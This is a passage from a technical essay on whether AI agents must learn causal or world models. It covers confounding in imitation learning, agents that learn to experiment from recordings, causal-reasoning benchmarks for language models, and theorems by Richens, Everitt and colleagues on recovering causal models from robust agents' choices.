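Their remedy relies on acting in the environment. They train a single network that also receives a mask, a list of the scene features it may use. With n features there are 2ⁿ masks, and each represents a guess about which features caused the expert's behaviour. The network then plays some episodes under different masks, and a regression finds which features go with high reward. On the two simplest tasks, a few tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes. The method also improved play in three Atari games. Asking the expert what it would do in selected situations worked on the simple tasks but not in the Atari games. A standard algorithm for finding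 causes in passive records was no use because it relies on an assumption called faithfulness, which their setting violates.

However, a system can learn to ignore a misleading feature without acting if its designers already know which feature it is. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat the previous action. Because the designers knew about this shortcut, they could train the imitators to avoid it using only recordings. Misleading features are harder to identify in advance when people teach a system its goals by choosing between pairs of behaviours. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks by Tien and colleagues, in which systems trained this way mistook what people were rewarding even after large numbers of comparisons.

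### Learning from one's own guesses

An imitator can also go wrong even when it predicts the expert perfectly and has no misleading light to follow. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show only the choice and the result. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

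The model now has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, so it opens box 1 with probability 1/2, as the expert did. Suppose it picks box 1 and, before looking inside, predicts what it will find. The prize was there every time the expert chose box 1, so P(prize | box 1) = 1, and the model predicts success with certainty. But the expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the expert knew where it was. The model chose at random, so the correct probability is P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2.

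Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. If a model treats its own action as an observation, its updated belief in θ is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a). The middle factor is the probability that the *expert* would take this action if θ were true. The model must leave this factor out when it took the action itself.

Leaving the middle factor in can cause lasting errors when the model chooses repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues built a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A somewhat unreliable expert, who knows the best arm, pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the imitator starts with a 20 per cent belief that each arm is best, then pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it counts its own pull as evidence, the possibility that arm 3 is best gets a weight of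 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the same possibility for each other arm gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Its belief in arm 3 therefore rises to a third, even though the pull failed. Without the middle factor, the belief falls to about 8 per cent. In three sample runs of twenty rounds, the model that learned from its own pulls got stuck on a wrong arm twice, while the corrected model came to favour the best arm in all three. Slot machines of this kind are the standard example of learning at the level of doing, as in a table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). The uncorrected imitator, however, still reasons at the level of seeing even though it pulls the arms itself.

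The same thing can happen to a language model, because its own earlier words enter its context in the same form as the user's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, is told the restaurant serves tacos instead, and later goes back to cheeseburgers. They expect the effect to be small when the context reveals most of what the human writers knew, for example when the prompt includes the menu, but it can be large when the context is ambiguous and the model cannot find out more.

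Training can remove the error if the model chooses an action and is then corrected with what the expert would have done at that point. This requires an expert who is available during training. With recordings alone, the training fails as soon as the model chooses something the recorded expert didn't, because the recording does not show what would have followed. Another recording that starts with the model's choice can't reliably fill the gap, since it may come from a case where the prize was in the other box. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would not help. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem.

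### Learning to experiment from recordings

All of this depends on the expert knowing something that the recording leaves out. If the expert starts without the answer and finds it by experiment, the recording contains the evidence behind its later choices. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on such recordings.

Their argument that this can work starts with an expert that first sets every variable in a system in turn, then uses what it has learned to reach a goal. The first phase is a fixed routine, so an imitator can copy it on a system it has never seen. The imitator then has all the information it needs to work out the causal structure, so it could in principle choose well in the second phase. This does not prove that training will produce such an agent, so they also ran experiments.

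The main task had five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph. The graph, the strength of each link and the amount of noise changed in every episode. In the first phase, the agent made five interventions, each setting one variable to 4 or −4, and saw all the values before and after. It was then told which variable to maximize and had to pick the best intervention. The agents learned only by predicting the actions of an expert, which intervened on each variable in order from a random starting point and then took the optimal action.

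The training recordings covered 1,277 graph structures. D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly, though the two could still correlate through a common cause. In the tests, D was the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to make E large. In the harder version, the right variable to set was D itself, which had never helped make E large in training.

The agents came close to the best possible reward in both versions. Simple rules can also do fairly well on this task, so the researchers compared the agents' choices with those of four such rules. One repeated whichever intervention had given the highest value, another looked for the largest change, and two relied on correlations. The agents' choices matched the expert's much more closely than those of any simple rule. In a larger task with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agents experimented on the right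 five even for combinations missing from the training data.

The agents did much worse when they could only watch the system in the first phase, though still better than with no first phase at all. Their generalisation weakened when the researchers cut the number of training structures to 428, and it was poor with 195. So the agents learned a method for finding causes from passive data that was varied enough, but they still had to apply the method themselves to find a particular new cause.

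Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It played a game in which an object earned a reward for having a unique colour, shape or texture, and the player had to experiment to find out which feature counted. After four worked examples that covered two of the features, Chinchilla could handle the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The result was also fragile, because when the player in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, Chinchilla did drastically worse if the feature missing from the examples was texture, which was tested last.

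These were small, simple worlds, and the researchers expect active training to produce more robust strategies. But their work exposes a weak step in applying the hierarchy theorem to language models. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* counts virtually all current language models among systems that learn exclusively from observational data, and concludes that they are "provably restricted" to the first level. But passive data can contain other people's interventions, and text contains many of them. A debugging log, for instance, records someone changing a line of code and seeing what happened. The theorem does not rule out learning causes from such records. Doing so is still difficult in practice, because text mixes reports of experiments with hearsay and mere correlations, and it is not always clear which is which.

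### Causation as ordinary probability

If prediction from the right records can answer questions about interventions, causal reasoning may not be a separate kind of reasoning. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that standard probability can handle any causal question without special notation, and calls Pearl's rules for the do-operator "syntactic sugar".

The idea is to put the intervention into the model as one more variable. Let F stand for what an outsider does to lamp X: leave it alone, force it on or force it off. In the wiring where Y drives X, we get

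P(Y on | X on, F = leave alone) = 0.8

P(Y on | X on, F = force on) = 0.5

Both are ordinary conditional probabilities, and seeing and doing now correspond to different values of F. The boxes work the same way if the model has a variable for who made the choice. Ortega and colleagues give similar advice, which is to use one symbol for an observed event and another for the same event when it is an intervention. Three yes-or-no events then have 64 possible histories instead of 8, so learning the richer description takes more data. To handle counterfactuals, the model also needs variables for the noise in each mechanism.

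This is one more reason to reject the general complaint about predictive objectives, but it doesn't get around the hierarchy theorem. If every record has F = leave alone, the second probability above can be anything in the range we calculated, and we need something other than the records to determine it. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger makes a similar point about earlier theories of causation in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*. Those theories tried to define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect in a given context, and he thinks they lacked an adequate account of confounding. The graphical theories that followed use causal assumptions as well as the joint distribution to infer the size of an effect. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* doesn't propose abolishing Pearl's framework either. The choice of notation matters less to the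 dispute about AI than whether the training data include cases where someone intervened, and whether the learner can recognise them.

### Causal questions for language models

Sceptics reply that language models have only memorised the answers. *Causal parrots* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2023), which Lampinen and colleagues discuss, argues that such models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", so we should not expect them to generalise. Chinchilla's success on a held-out feature is some evidence against this, but a stronger test would remove the familiar subject matter from causal questions and check whether models can still answer them.

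CLadder, a widely used benchmark, tests models with questions at all three of Pearl's levels, each supplied with a causal graph and the relevant probabilities. *Caliper* (2026) reports that language models score 50 to 70 per cent on benchmarks of this kind. CLadder's questions have yes-or-no answers, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. *Caliper* then replaced the variable names with meaningless placeholders and left the graph and the numbers unchanged. A model that worked from the structure should score the same after this change, but accuracy fell in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark that *Caliper* counted, across models from 3.8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

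So the models do rely on familiar words. Whether they rely on anything else depends on how large the drop is, since a reasoner with a sound causal model may also find smoking and cancer easier to think about than two placeholders. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is more critical. It reports that leading models score near the ceiling on CLadder's questions about association but well below it on interventions and counterfactuals. Between 2024 and 2026, models that reason at length before answering narrowed this gap, and the paper says most of the literature attributes the improvement to better completion of causal-sounding text. It gives no scores to support this interpretation, but says that performance drops sharply on unfamiliar graphs and renamed variables.

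Models have done better on other tests. Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared four models with people on problems where two independent causes share an effect. If the grass is wet, for instance, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely. GPT-3.5's answers were often nonsensical, but GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude were often closer to the correct probabilities than people were. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) has since extended the comparison to more than 20 models and 11 tasks, including versions with irrelevant context added.

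*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested six leading models on 1,360 causal traps to see whether they would treat questions about interventions as questions about association. It stresses that this error persists even in models trained to reason, though the rate it gives for GPT-5.2 is only 3.7 per cent. More worryingly, telling the models that an answer was wrong did not fix entrenched errors, and the more advanced models resisted generic corrections more. Feedback aimed at the faulty causal reasoning fixed between 53 and 59 per cent of the entrenched errors.

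CLadder also doesn't test the step that the hierarchy theorem is about. Its questions include the causal graph, so a model never has to decide whether the evidence supports a causal conclusion. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls the ability to decide this causal caution, and points out that an accurate calculation can still do harm if the data didn't justify a causal conclusion. Corr2Cause, another benchmark, comes closer to testing this ability because models see which variables correlate and must judge whether a given causal claim follows.

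The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik raises an objection that would apply even if models scored well. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Gopnik and three co-authors compare large AI models to writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others have found out. On this view, a model that answers correctly about aspirin is passing on the results of trials that people ran. Children have to work out many causes for themselves. *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain* (Gopnik, 2024) closely links that kind of learning to gaining control. An agent that learns what causes what can bring about more of what it wants, and trying to control things helps it learn what causes what.

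She is surely right about where the knowledge comes from, but most adults also learned what they know about aspirin from other people. Secondhand knowledge becomes a handicap when a system encounters something nobody has written about. Lampinen's agents coped with that on a very small scale, because they had learned how to experiment from the recordings and the test let them do it. A model that can only answer questions about a new drug or machine can't experiment, so until someone runs the trial, it has to rely on assumptions from cases it has read about.

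## Must an agent that adapts to changed environments have a causal model?

Records alone often can't determine what an intervention would do. But an agent only needs to choose well, not answer every causal question, and something else, such as a preference for simple rules, might lead it to good choices after a shift without any knowledge of causes. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out. Neither do earlier theorems about transferring knowledge between environments, because they assume that everything the agent takes for granted has the form of a causal graph. Richens and Everitt try to avoid that assumption. They claim that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its architecture or training.

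One of their examples is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a new ward, where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't practise on the new patients first. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and their symptoms affect one another.

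### Decisions, shifts and regret

The theorem describes an agent's task with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance variables describe the environment. A decision node D gets its value from the agent's policy, and the arrows into it show what the agent observes. A utility node U measures how well the agent has done, as a number calculated from the node's direct causes. The chance variables must include every common cause of the others, though the agent need not observe them.

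Each chance variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents. The graph and these tables form a causal Bayesian network. We can use it to predict what we would observe and what would happen if we intervened, but not to work out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The two wirings in which lamp X drives lamp Y share one such network, so we can't use the theorem to distinguish them.

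Shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples include forcing a lamp on, switching it to its opposite state, and moving an object two metres to the left. More general interventions could make Y depend on X, which would create a loop if Y already caused X, so defining them would require knowing the causal graph in advance. A mixture of local interventions applies each of several interventions with a given probability. For example, a ward in which two thirds of the patients have had a treatment is a mixture.

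One of the two assumptions Richens and Everitt make about the task is that the decision does not affect any part of the environment that affects the utility. They call this an unmediated decision. Classification usually satisfies this assumption, since labelling a photograph doesn't change what is in it. The CoinRun task does not, because the agent's actions move its character around the level.

The theorem also assumes domain dependence, meaning that no single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment. This excludes tasks where one decision is always right and tasks where the agent sees everything that affects its utility, since it can then pick the best decision in each situation without knowing how often the situation arises or why. Rodney Brooks's robots, which checked the world through their sensors instead of modelling it, come closest to this second case. The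 theorem therefore doesn't count against Brooks's approach when the sensors show everything that matters to the task.

### The three theorems

The first theorem concerns perfect agents. For almost all tasks that meet the two assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint distribution over all variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly, including those the agent never observes. "Almost all" has the same technical meaning as in the hierarchy theorem.

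The second theorem allows for mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every shift, the same policies determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the bound on the error in each of the model's probabilities is proportional to δ. The recovered graph may omit weak causal links, but every link it includes is real.

The third theorem proves the converse, that one can use the true causal model to calculate the best policy for any utility defined on the environment's variables, under any soft intervention. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the resulting regret grows in proportion to ε. The result for an exact model was already well known.

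Richens and Everitt offer their theorem as a more precise replacement for Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often taken to mean that every good controller must have a model of what it controls. They point out that the 1970 theorem shows only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial.

### Reading the wiring from a gambler's bets

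An appendix to their paper sketches the proof for one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. The lamp machine can serve as an example. Suppose X drives Y through the loose contact, so that Y matches X 80 per cent of the time. A gambler who can't see the lamps may accept or decline a bet that costs £6 and pays £5 for each lit lamp. If she accepts, she gains £4 when both lamps are on, loses £1 when one is on and loses £6 when neither is. She always knows what has been done to the machine, and she always makes the better choice. An observer who knows the stakes, but also can't see the lamps, wants to work out the wiring from her choices.

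1. The observer has X forced on, and the gambler accepts. This shows only that her expected gain, E, is positive.
2. The observer looks for an intervention that would make her decline. The stakes alone supply one, since she loses £6 if both lamps are forced off.
3. The observer mixes the two interventions. With probability q, X is forced on, and otherwise both lamps are forced off. The gambler knows q but not which of the two happened. Her expected gain is qE − 6(1 − q), which rises in a straight line as q increases, so her choice flips exactly once.
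4. By trying many values of q, the observer finds that she starts accepting at q = 2/3. Her expected gain there must be zero, so E = 6(1 − q)/q = 3.
5. With X on, she gains £4 if Y is on and loses £1 if it is off. If p is the probability that Y is on, 4p − (1 − p) = 3, and so p = 0.8.

The observer then repeats the procedure for the other ways of forcing one lamp:

| Intervention | Gambler's choice | Mixed with | Choice flips at q = | Expected gain | What the observer learns |
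|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X forced on | Accept | Both forced off | 2/3 | £3.00 | Y is on 80% of the time |
| X forced off | Decline | Both forced on | 4/9 | −£5.00 | Y is on 20% of the time |
| Y forced on | Accept | Both forced off | 4/5 | £1.50 | X is on 50% of the time |
| Y forced off | Decline | Both forced on | 8/15 | −£3.50 | X is on 50% of the time |

Forcing X changes Y, but forcing Y does not change X, so X drives Y. The observer can also calculate that both lamps are normally on together 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of the time, which is the frequency in the original records.

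If Y caused X instead, forcing X on would leave Y on half the time. The bet would then be worth £1.50, and a perfect gambler's choice in the first row would switch at q = 4/5 instead of 2/3. Although the two machines produce identical records, the right choice differs between them for any q between 2/3 and 4/5. A gambler who gets all these bets right has in effect shown which machine she is betting on.

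With more variables, the proof starts at the direct causes of the utility and works backwards. To find the probabilities for one variable, the observer holds all the others fixed except those on a path from it to the utility, whose probabilities are already known. A further local intervention merges all but one of the variable's values, leaving one unknown number, which the observer works out from the flip. The observer then changes the held variables one at a time. If changing one alters the number, that variable is a parent. Some variables affect the utility only because the agent observes them as clues. For these, the observer blocks all the agent's other inputs and watches how it responds to the remaining one.

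An imperfect gambler's choices give the observer a less precise estimate. If she tolerates an expected loss of up to 30 pence, her choice in the first row may flip anywhere between q = 0.63 and q = 0.70, so the observer knows only that the probability for Y is between 0.71 and 0.89. If she tolerates only 3 pence, the observer can narrow that probability to between 0.79 and 0.81. A tenth of the regret therefore gives about a tenth of the error. If the probability of Y were 55 per cent with X forced on and 50 per cent with X forced off, the 30-pence gambler's choices would not reveal any link between X and Y.

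Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure by simulation. They generated 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, in which X caused Y or Y caused X, and simulated agents that chose at random whenever the worse decision fell within a regret bound. When the bound was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the procedure found the right causal direction in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with half by guessing. The simulation calculated the agents' choices from the true model, with no learning involved, so it tests how well an observer can recover a causal model from good decisions. It gives no evidence about whether or how trained systems come to make good decisions.

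### What the agent has "learned"

In the theorem, an agent has learned a causal model if someone can recover the model from the agent's policies. Richens and Everitt call the policies and the model informationally equivalent, because the agent's choices are enough to answer any question you could answer with the model. A printed table of flip points for the lamp machine would meet this standard, because it contains the information about which lamp drives which, even though no part of it represents a wire.

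*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the phrase "world model" in the paper's title misleading because it implies that an agent's thinking draws on a distinct part that represents the world, whereas the theorem concerns only behaviour. The post compares the theorem to the result that anyone whose bets obey certain axioms acts as if maximising some utility function, which doesn't show that anybody calculates one. It instead describes the procedure as bringing out an agent's implied beliefs about causes, for variables the observer has chosen. This seems to me the right reading of the proof, and it means that the theorem can't answer Pearl's complaint that language models contain no causal model, because answering it requires looking inside them.

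The word "model" also covers several things. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) distinguish a predictor, which gives what is likely to happen next; a representation, which turns raw observations into usable variables; and a causal model, which specifies mechanisms. Even a predictor that takes the agent's action as an input is not necessarily causal, because its forecasts give the effects of actions only if nothing hidden influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes. The imitator with the two boxes failed this condition because the expert's knowledge of the prize influenced both.

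It is also a stretch to say that the agent "learned" a causal model, because the proof doesn't depend on where the policies come from. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients who may have either of two undetectable diseases. When a treatment removes one disease, the doctor might adapt by trial and error, prescribing at random for a while and seeing who improves. An observer could still work out from the doctor's eventual habits whether one disease causes the other, but the doctor may never have known this, even after adapting. The same is true of a gambler who tries both options a few thousand times after every change to the lamps and then sticks with the better one.

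So the theorem supports a claim about what an agent already knows only if the agent adapts without practising in the new environment. Richens and Everitt say this is the case that interests them. An agent that can relearn after each shift may not need a causal model, though relearning is a poor option when early mistakes are dangerous, as they are for a doctor or a driver.

### How much the theorem asks of an agent

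Each lamp allows four local interventions: leave it alone, force it on, force it off or invert it. Ten lamps allow 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, and the theorem requires low regret under every mixture of these. Richens and Everitt list this requirement as a limitation. They expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. A gambler who copes only when someone forces Y, for example, reveals nothing about how Y responds to X.

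The theorem implies that an agent whose policies don't contain the causal model must do badly after at least one shift. It doesn't imply that such shifts are common. A gambler who wrongly believes that Y drives X still makes the right choice in all four cases where someone simply forces one lamp on or off. She chooses wrongly only in some of the mixtures, such as those in the first row of the table with q between 2/3 and 4/5, where she declines bets worth up to £1.20.

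Different stakes would also reveal her mistake. If the bet cost £8 instead of £6, taking it with X forced on would gain her £1 on average, but she would expect to lose 50 pence and decline. Varying an agent's goals can therefore reveal some of what varying its environment reveals. Later theorems about agents with many goals use this idea.

The exceptions to "almost all" may matter more in practice than the phrase suggests. Suppose the bet paid out only when both lamps were lit. With X off, the gambler would lose her stake whatever Y did, so she would never need to know how Y behaves when X is off, and we couldn't infer it from her choices. This exception depends on two payoffs being exactly equal, which has zero probability if payoffs are drawn at random. But people don't draw goals at random, and they deliberately define many of their goals so that most of what happens makes no difference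 to the payoff.

### Why both sides cite the result

The theorem supplies a missing step in the argument against correlational learning by showing that robustness of this kind requires answers to questions about interventions. It also limits what any method can learn from given data. If a method reliably turned some training data into low-regret policies for all these shifts, the policies would reveal the causal model, so the data must have been enough to identify it. Richens and Everitt apply this to a classifier whose labels cause its input features, as a disease causes symptoms. Without added assumptions, labelled examples from a single environment don't show whether the labels cause the features or the reverse. Unlabelled examples from changed environments can help, because if the labels cause the features, changing the labels also changes the features. The lamp records are a small example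 of the same limit on data, since they don't show whether to start accepting at 2/3 or at 4/5.

Defenders of learning from data can use the same theorem. If an agent needs this causal information to keep its regret low across many environments, then training it to keep regret low rewards it for learning the information, without anyone building it in. By the third theorem, the resulting model would also serve other goals in the same environment. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how general competence emerges from narrow training objectives. They add that the incentive is not enough where the model can't be identified from the training data. Slides on the paper from Causal Incentives (2024) list both conclusions, that agents can't generalise where the causal model can't be learned and that they have an incentive to learn it where the training distribution is rich.

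It is disputed whether correlational learning can produce such an agent, but the theorem gives no reason to think it can't. A network can learn the effects of interventions by predicting the results of experiments, as the example of setting lamp X by a coin toss showed. If the network had enough labelled records of experiments on both lamps, the gambler could use its predictions to work out where to flip in every row of the table, so by the theorem's standard the network would have learned a causal model. The theorem therefore counts against learning from unvaried records and against the view that robust agents can manage without causal information, but not against acquiring that information through prediction.

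### When decisions change the environment

The original theorem excludes agents that affect their environment, as most do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version that includes them. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), explains the method with an AI system that controls a garden sprinkler. The system knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. It is rewarded when the grass is wet and penalized for using water, so its decision affects the utility both directly and through the grass.

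Their algorithm again finds the mixture at which the best decision flips. In their numerical example, the agent scores a point when its decision matches a hidden variable A. When another variable is forced to 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7. The algorithm mixes this intervention, used with probability q, with one that forces A to 1. The agent's decision flips at q = 5/7, from which the algorithm correctly recovers 0.7.

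The workshop version allows mediated decisions but requires more prior knowledge. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, this means knowing how wet the grass gets under each combination of sprinkler and rain, so the algorithm only has to recover how the month affects the rain. The effects of an agent's own actions are arguably its most important causal knowledge, and the algorithm takes them as given. It also needs a perfectly optimal agent, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. It would be impractical for an environment with hundreds of variables, so I would treat it as a proof that recovery is possible in principle.

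The same method extends to several agents. One robust agent can be enough to recover the whole causal model and, from it, calculate the best policies for the others. But Ceriscioli and Mohan treat each of the other agents as a chance variable with a fixed policy, so their result doesn't cover opponents that adapt.

The algorithm also applies to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and sees only part of the current state. It represents two consecutive steps as one influence diagram and treats the earlier action as another chance variable. The causal links between these two steps hold for all later ones if the rules of the environment stay the same, but may not if the rules change. In the paper's example, a farm's irrigation system has almost no effect on soil moisture in the rainy season because the soil is already saturated.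 A model recovered from two rainy days would show no link between irrigation and moisture, and would be badly wrong in the dry season.

### When nobody announces the shift

The gambler always knew what had been done to the machine. In one respect this assumption makes the theorem stronger, because the theorem also covers agents that cope without being told about a shift. As Richens and Everitt note, such an agent would cope just as well if it were told and ignored the information. But few agents could cope without being told. A gambler who can't see the lamps and hears nothing about them has to follow the same policy after every shift. Compared with the right choice, always declining costs her £4 when both lamps are forced on, and always accepting costs her £6 when both are forced off. Her best policy against the worst case is to accept at random 40 per cent of the time, and even then she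 can lose £2.40 on average. She doesn't meet any useful regret bound, so we can't conclude anything about her from the theorem.

In a related objection, the *Summary* notes that real agents learn about changes through senses that are part of the world, whereas the theorem's agent learns of each intervention from outside the causal graph. It also questions whether blocking an agent's inputs, which the proof relies on, counts as a local intervention. Setting an observed variable to a constant would hide it from the agent but also disturb everything else the variable affects.

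Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study an agent that has to work out the shift for itself. They imagine a delivery rover that learned its job in a city with mild weather and now works somewhere with different friction and visibility. Their planner assigns a probability to each combination of current state and possible shift, and updates this joint belief by Bayes' rule after every observation. The belief has to be joint because the same observation can be evidence about both the state and the shift. For example, a slipping wheel may mean ice at this spot or less friction everywhere.

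A variable's new distribution is not always enough to identify the shift. In the paper's example, two different alterations could explain why a fair coin begins to land on one side three quarters of the time. The difference matters when the altered variable has causes of its own. Suppose lamp Y, which depends on lamp X, is now on 75 per cent of the time. Someone may have rewired Y to be on for half of the time it would have been off. In that case, Y is on 90 per cent of the time when X is on and 60 per cent when X is off. Or the rewiring may turn Y on whenever it would have been off, and off for half of the time it would have been on. Y is then on 60 per cent of the time when X is on and 90 per cent when X is off. A planner that starts with equal belief in both possibilities and then sees both lamps on should raise its belief in the first to 60 per cent.

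Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that when a planner keeps track of possible shifts, the value of its best plan is still a piecewise linear and convex function of its belief. The expected reward of any fixed plan is an average over the possible states and shifts, weighted by the planner's belief, so it is linear in that belief. The value of the best plan is the maximum of these linear functions at each belief, which makes it piecewise linear and convex. Without this property, keeping track of shifts could make planning much harder. Standard POMDP algorithms depend on it and can therefore still be used.

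The main text reports no experiments, and the designers give the planner both its causal model and its set of possible shifts. Like the third theorem, the result shows what an agent can do once it has a causal model, but not how it would get one. The set of shifts also has to include the one that occurs. If the rover's designers allow for changes in friction and visibility but not for a damaged wheel, the planner gives the damage a probability of zero, and no later observation can raise it.

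## Must an agent that can pursue many goals have a model of its environment?

The gambler in the last section had to cope with changes to a machine. An agent can also be general by pursuing many different goals in an environment that stays the same. Does this require a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action? Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem seems to imply that it does, judging by the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

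The theorem proves less than its title claims. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it rests on several strong assumptions. Even then, it shows only that a controller which makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The theorem counts such a policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state, even if that action is the same for every state. For example, if a controller has to keep the flow out of a tank as predictable as possible, a valve rusted shut does this perfectly at any water level, though it is not a model of the tank in the ordinary sense.

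A valve that has rusted shut can keep water off, but it can't also supply water when someone wants it. Richens and colleagues, including both people who proved the theorem on changed environments, ask what an agent must know if it can achieve many goals. They prove that such an agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment. The approximation improves as the agent fails less often or can handle longer tasks.

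### Goals with several steps

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite set of states and at least two actions, and each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model here means estimates of these transition probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, so the theorem doesn't cover irreversible accidents, such as a robot permanently breaking its only arm.

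The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states immediately, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal lists several sub-goals to achieve in order, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, by succeeding at every action in a fixed series, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The robot's best choice depends on how likely each option is to succeed, so it should look for the engineer if the repair is difficult.

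The theorem applies to imperfect agents. An agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

### How a choice reveals a probability

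The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible predictions. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a sticky door with probability P. An observer wants to know P but can only watch the robot's choices, and sets it this goal:

1. Raise the left arm or the right arm.
2. Press the button ten times, going back to the closed door after each press.
3. If you raised your left arm, the door must open at most k times. If you raised your right arm, it must open more than k times.

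Once the robot has raised an arm, it can't influence how often the door opens, so the only choice that matters is which arm to raise. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. A perfect robot therefore raises its right arm when k is 0, 1 or 2, and its left arm when k is 3 or more. The observer sees the robot switch at three, the median number of openings, and concludes that P is around 3/10. An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late, but only where the two predictions are about equally likely to come true.

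More presses give a more precise estimate. Each press adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so a goal with 50 presses has a depth of 101. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the formula gives √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. The formula has to cover every case, and in this one the robot's choices let us estimate P more precisely than that. A robot with this failure rate has to switch at exactly k = 25, which is possible only if P is between about 0.485 and 0.515.

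Even a poor agent reveals a good model if the agent can handle long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the robot only has to succeed a tenth as often as the best possible policy, but the formula gives the same 0.07 when n = 901.

For rare events, the bound can be larger than P itself. If the door opens once in a hundred presses, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015. A perfect robot with 50 presses raises its left arm even at k = 0 whenever P is below about 1.4 per cent, so we can't tell from its choices whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goals need not learn unlikely transitions, which is a serious gap if those transitions are dangerous.

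The theorem on changed environments didn't cover agents that see everything relevant to their reward, so robots like Brooks's might still have done without a model. In the new theorem, the agent sees the whole state but still has to know the transition probabilities, because its goals depend on what will happen next. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Model-free training, in which nobody builds in a model, could still produce a general agent, but that agent would have to learn how its environment behaves. Where that is too hard to learn, long tasks will be too hard as well.

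### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

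For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200. Deeper goals made no further difference. For agents with 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155. The error that remains at great depth is probably due to the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 pairs of state and action about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a 20 per cent chance from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

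Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. However, these agents had explicit world models, which they had learned from experience and used to make choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model an agent already has. It gives no evidence about whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

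### Agents with only immediate goals

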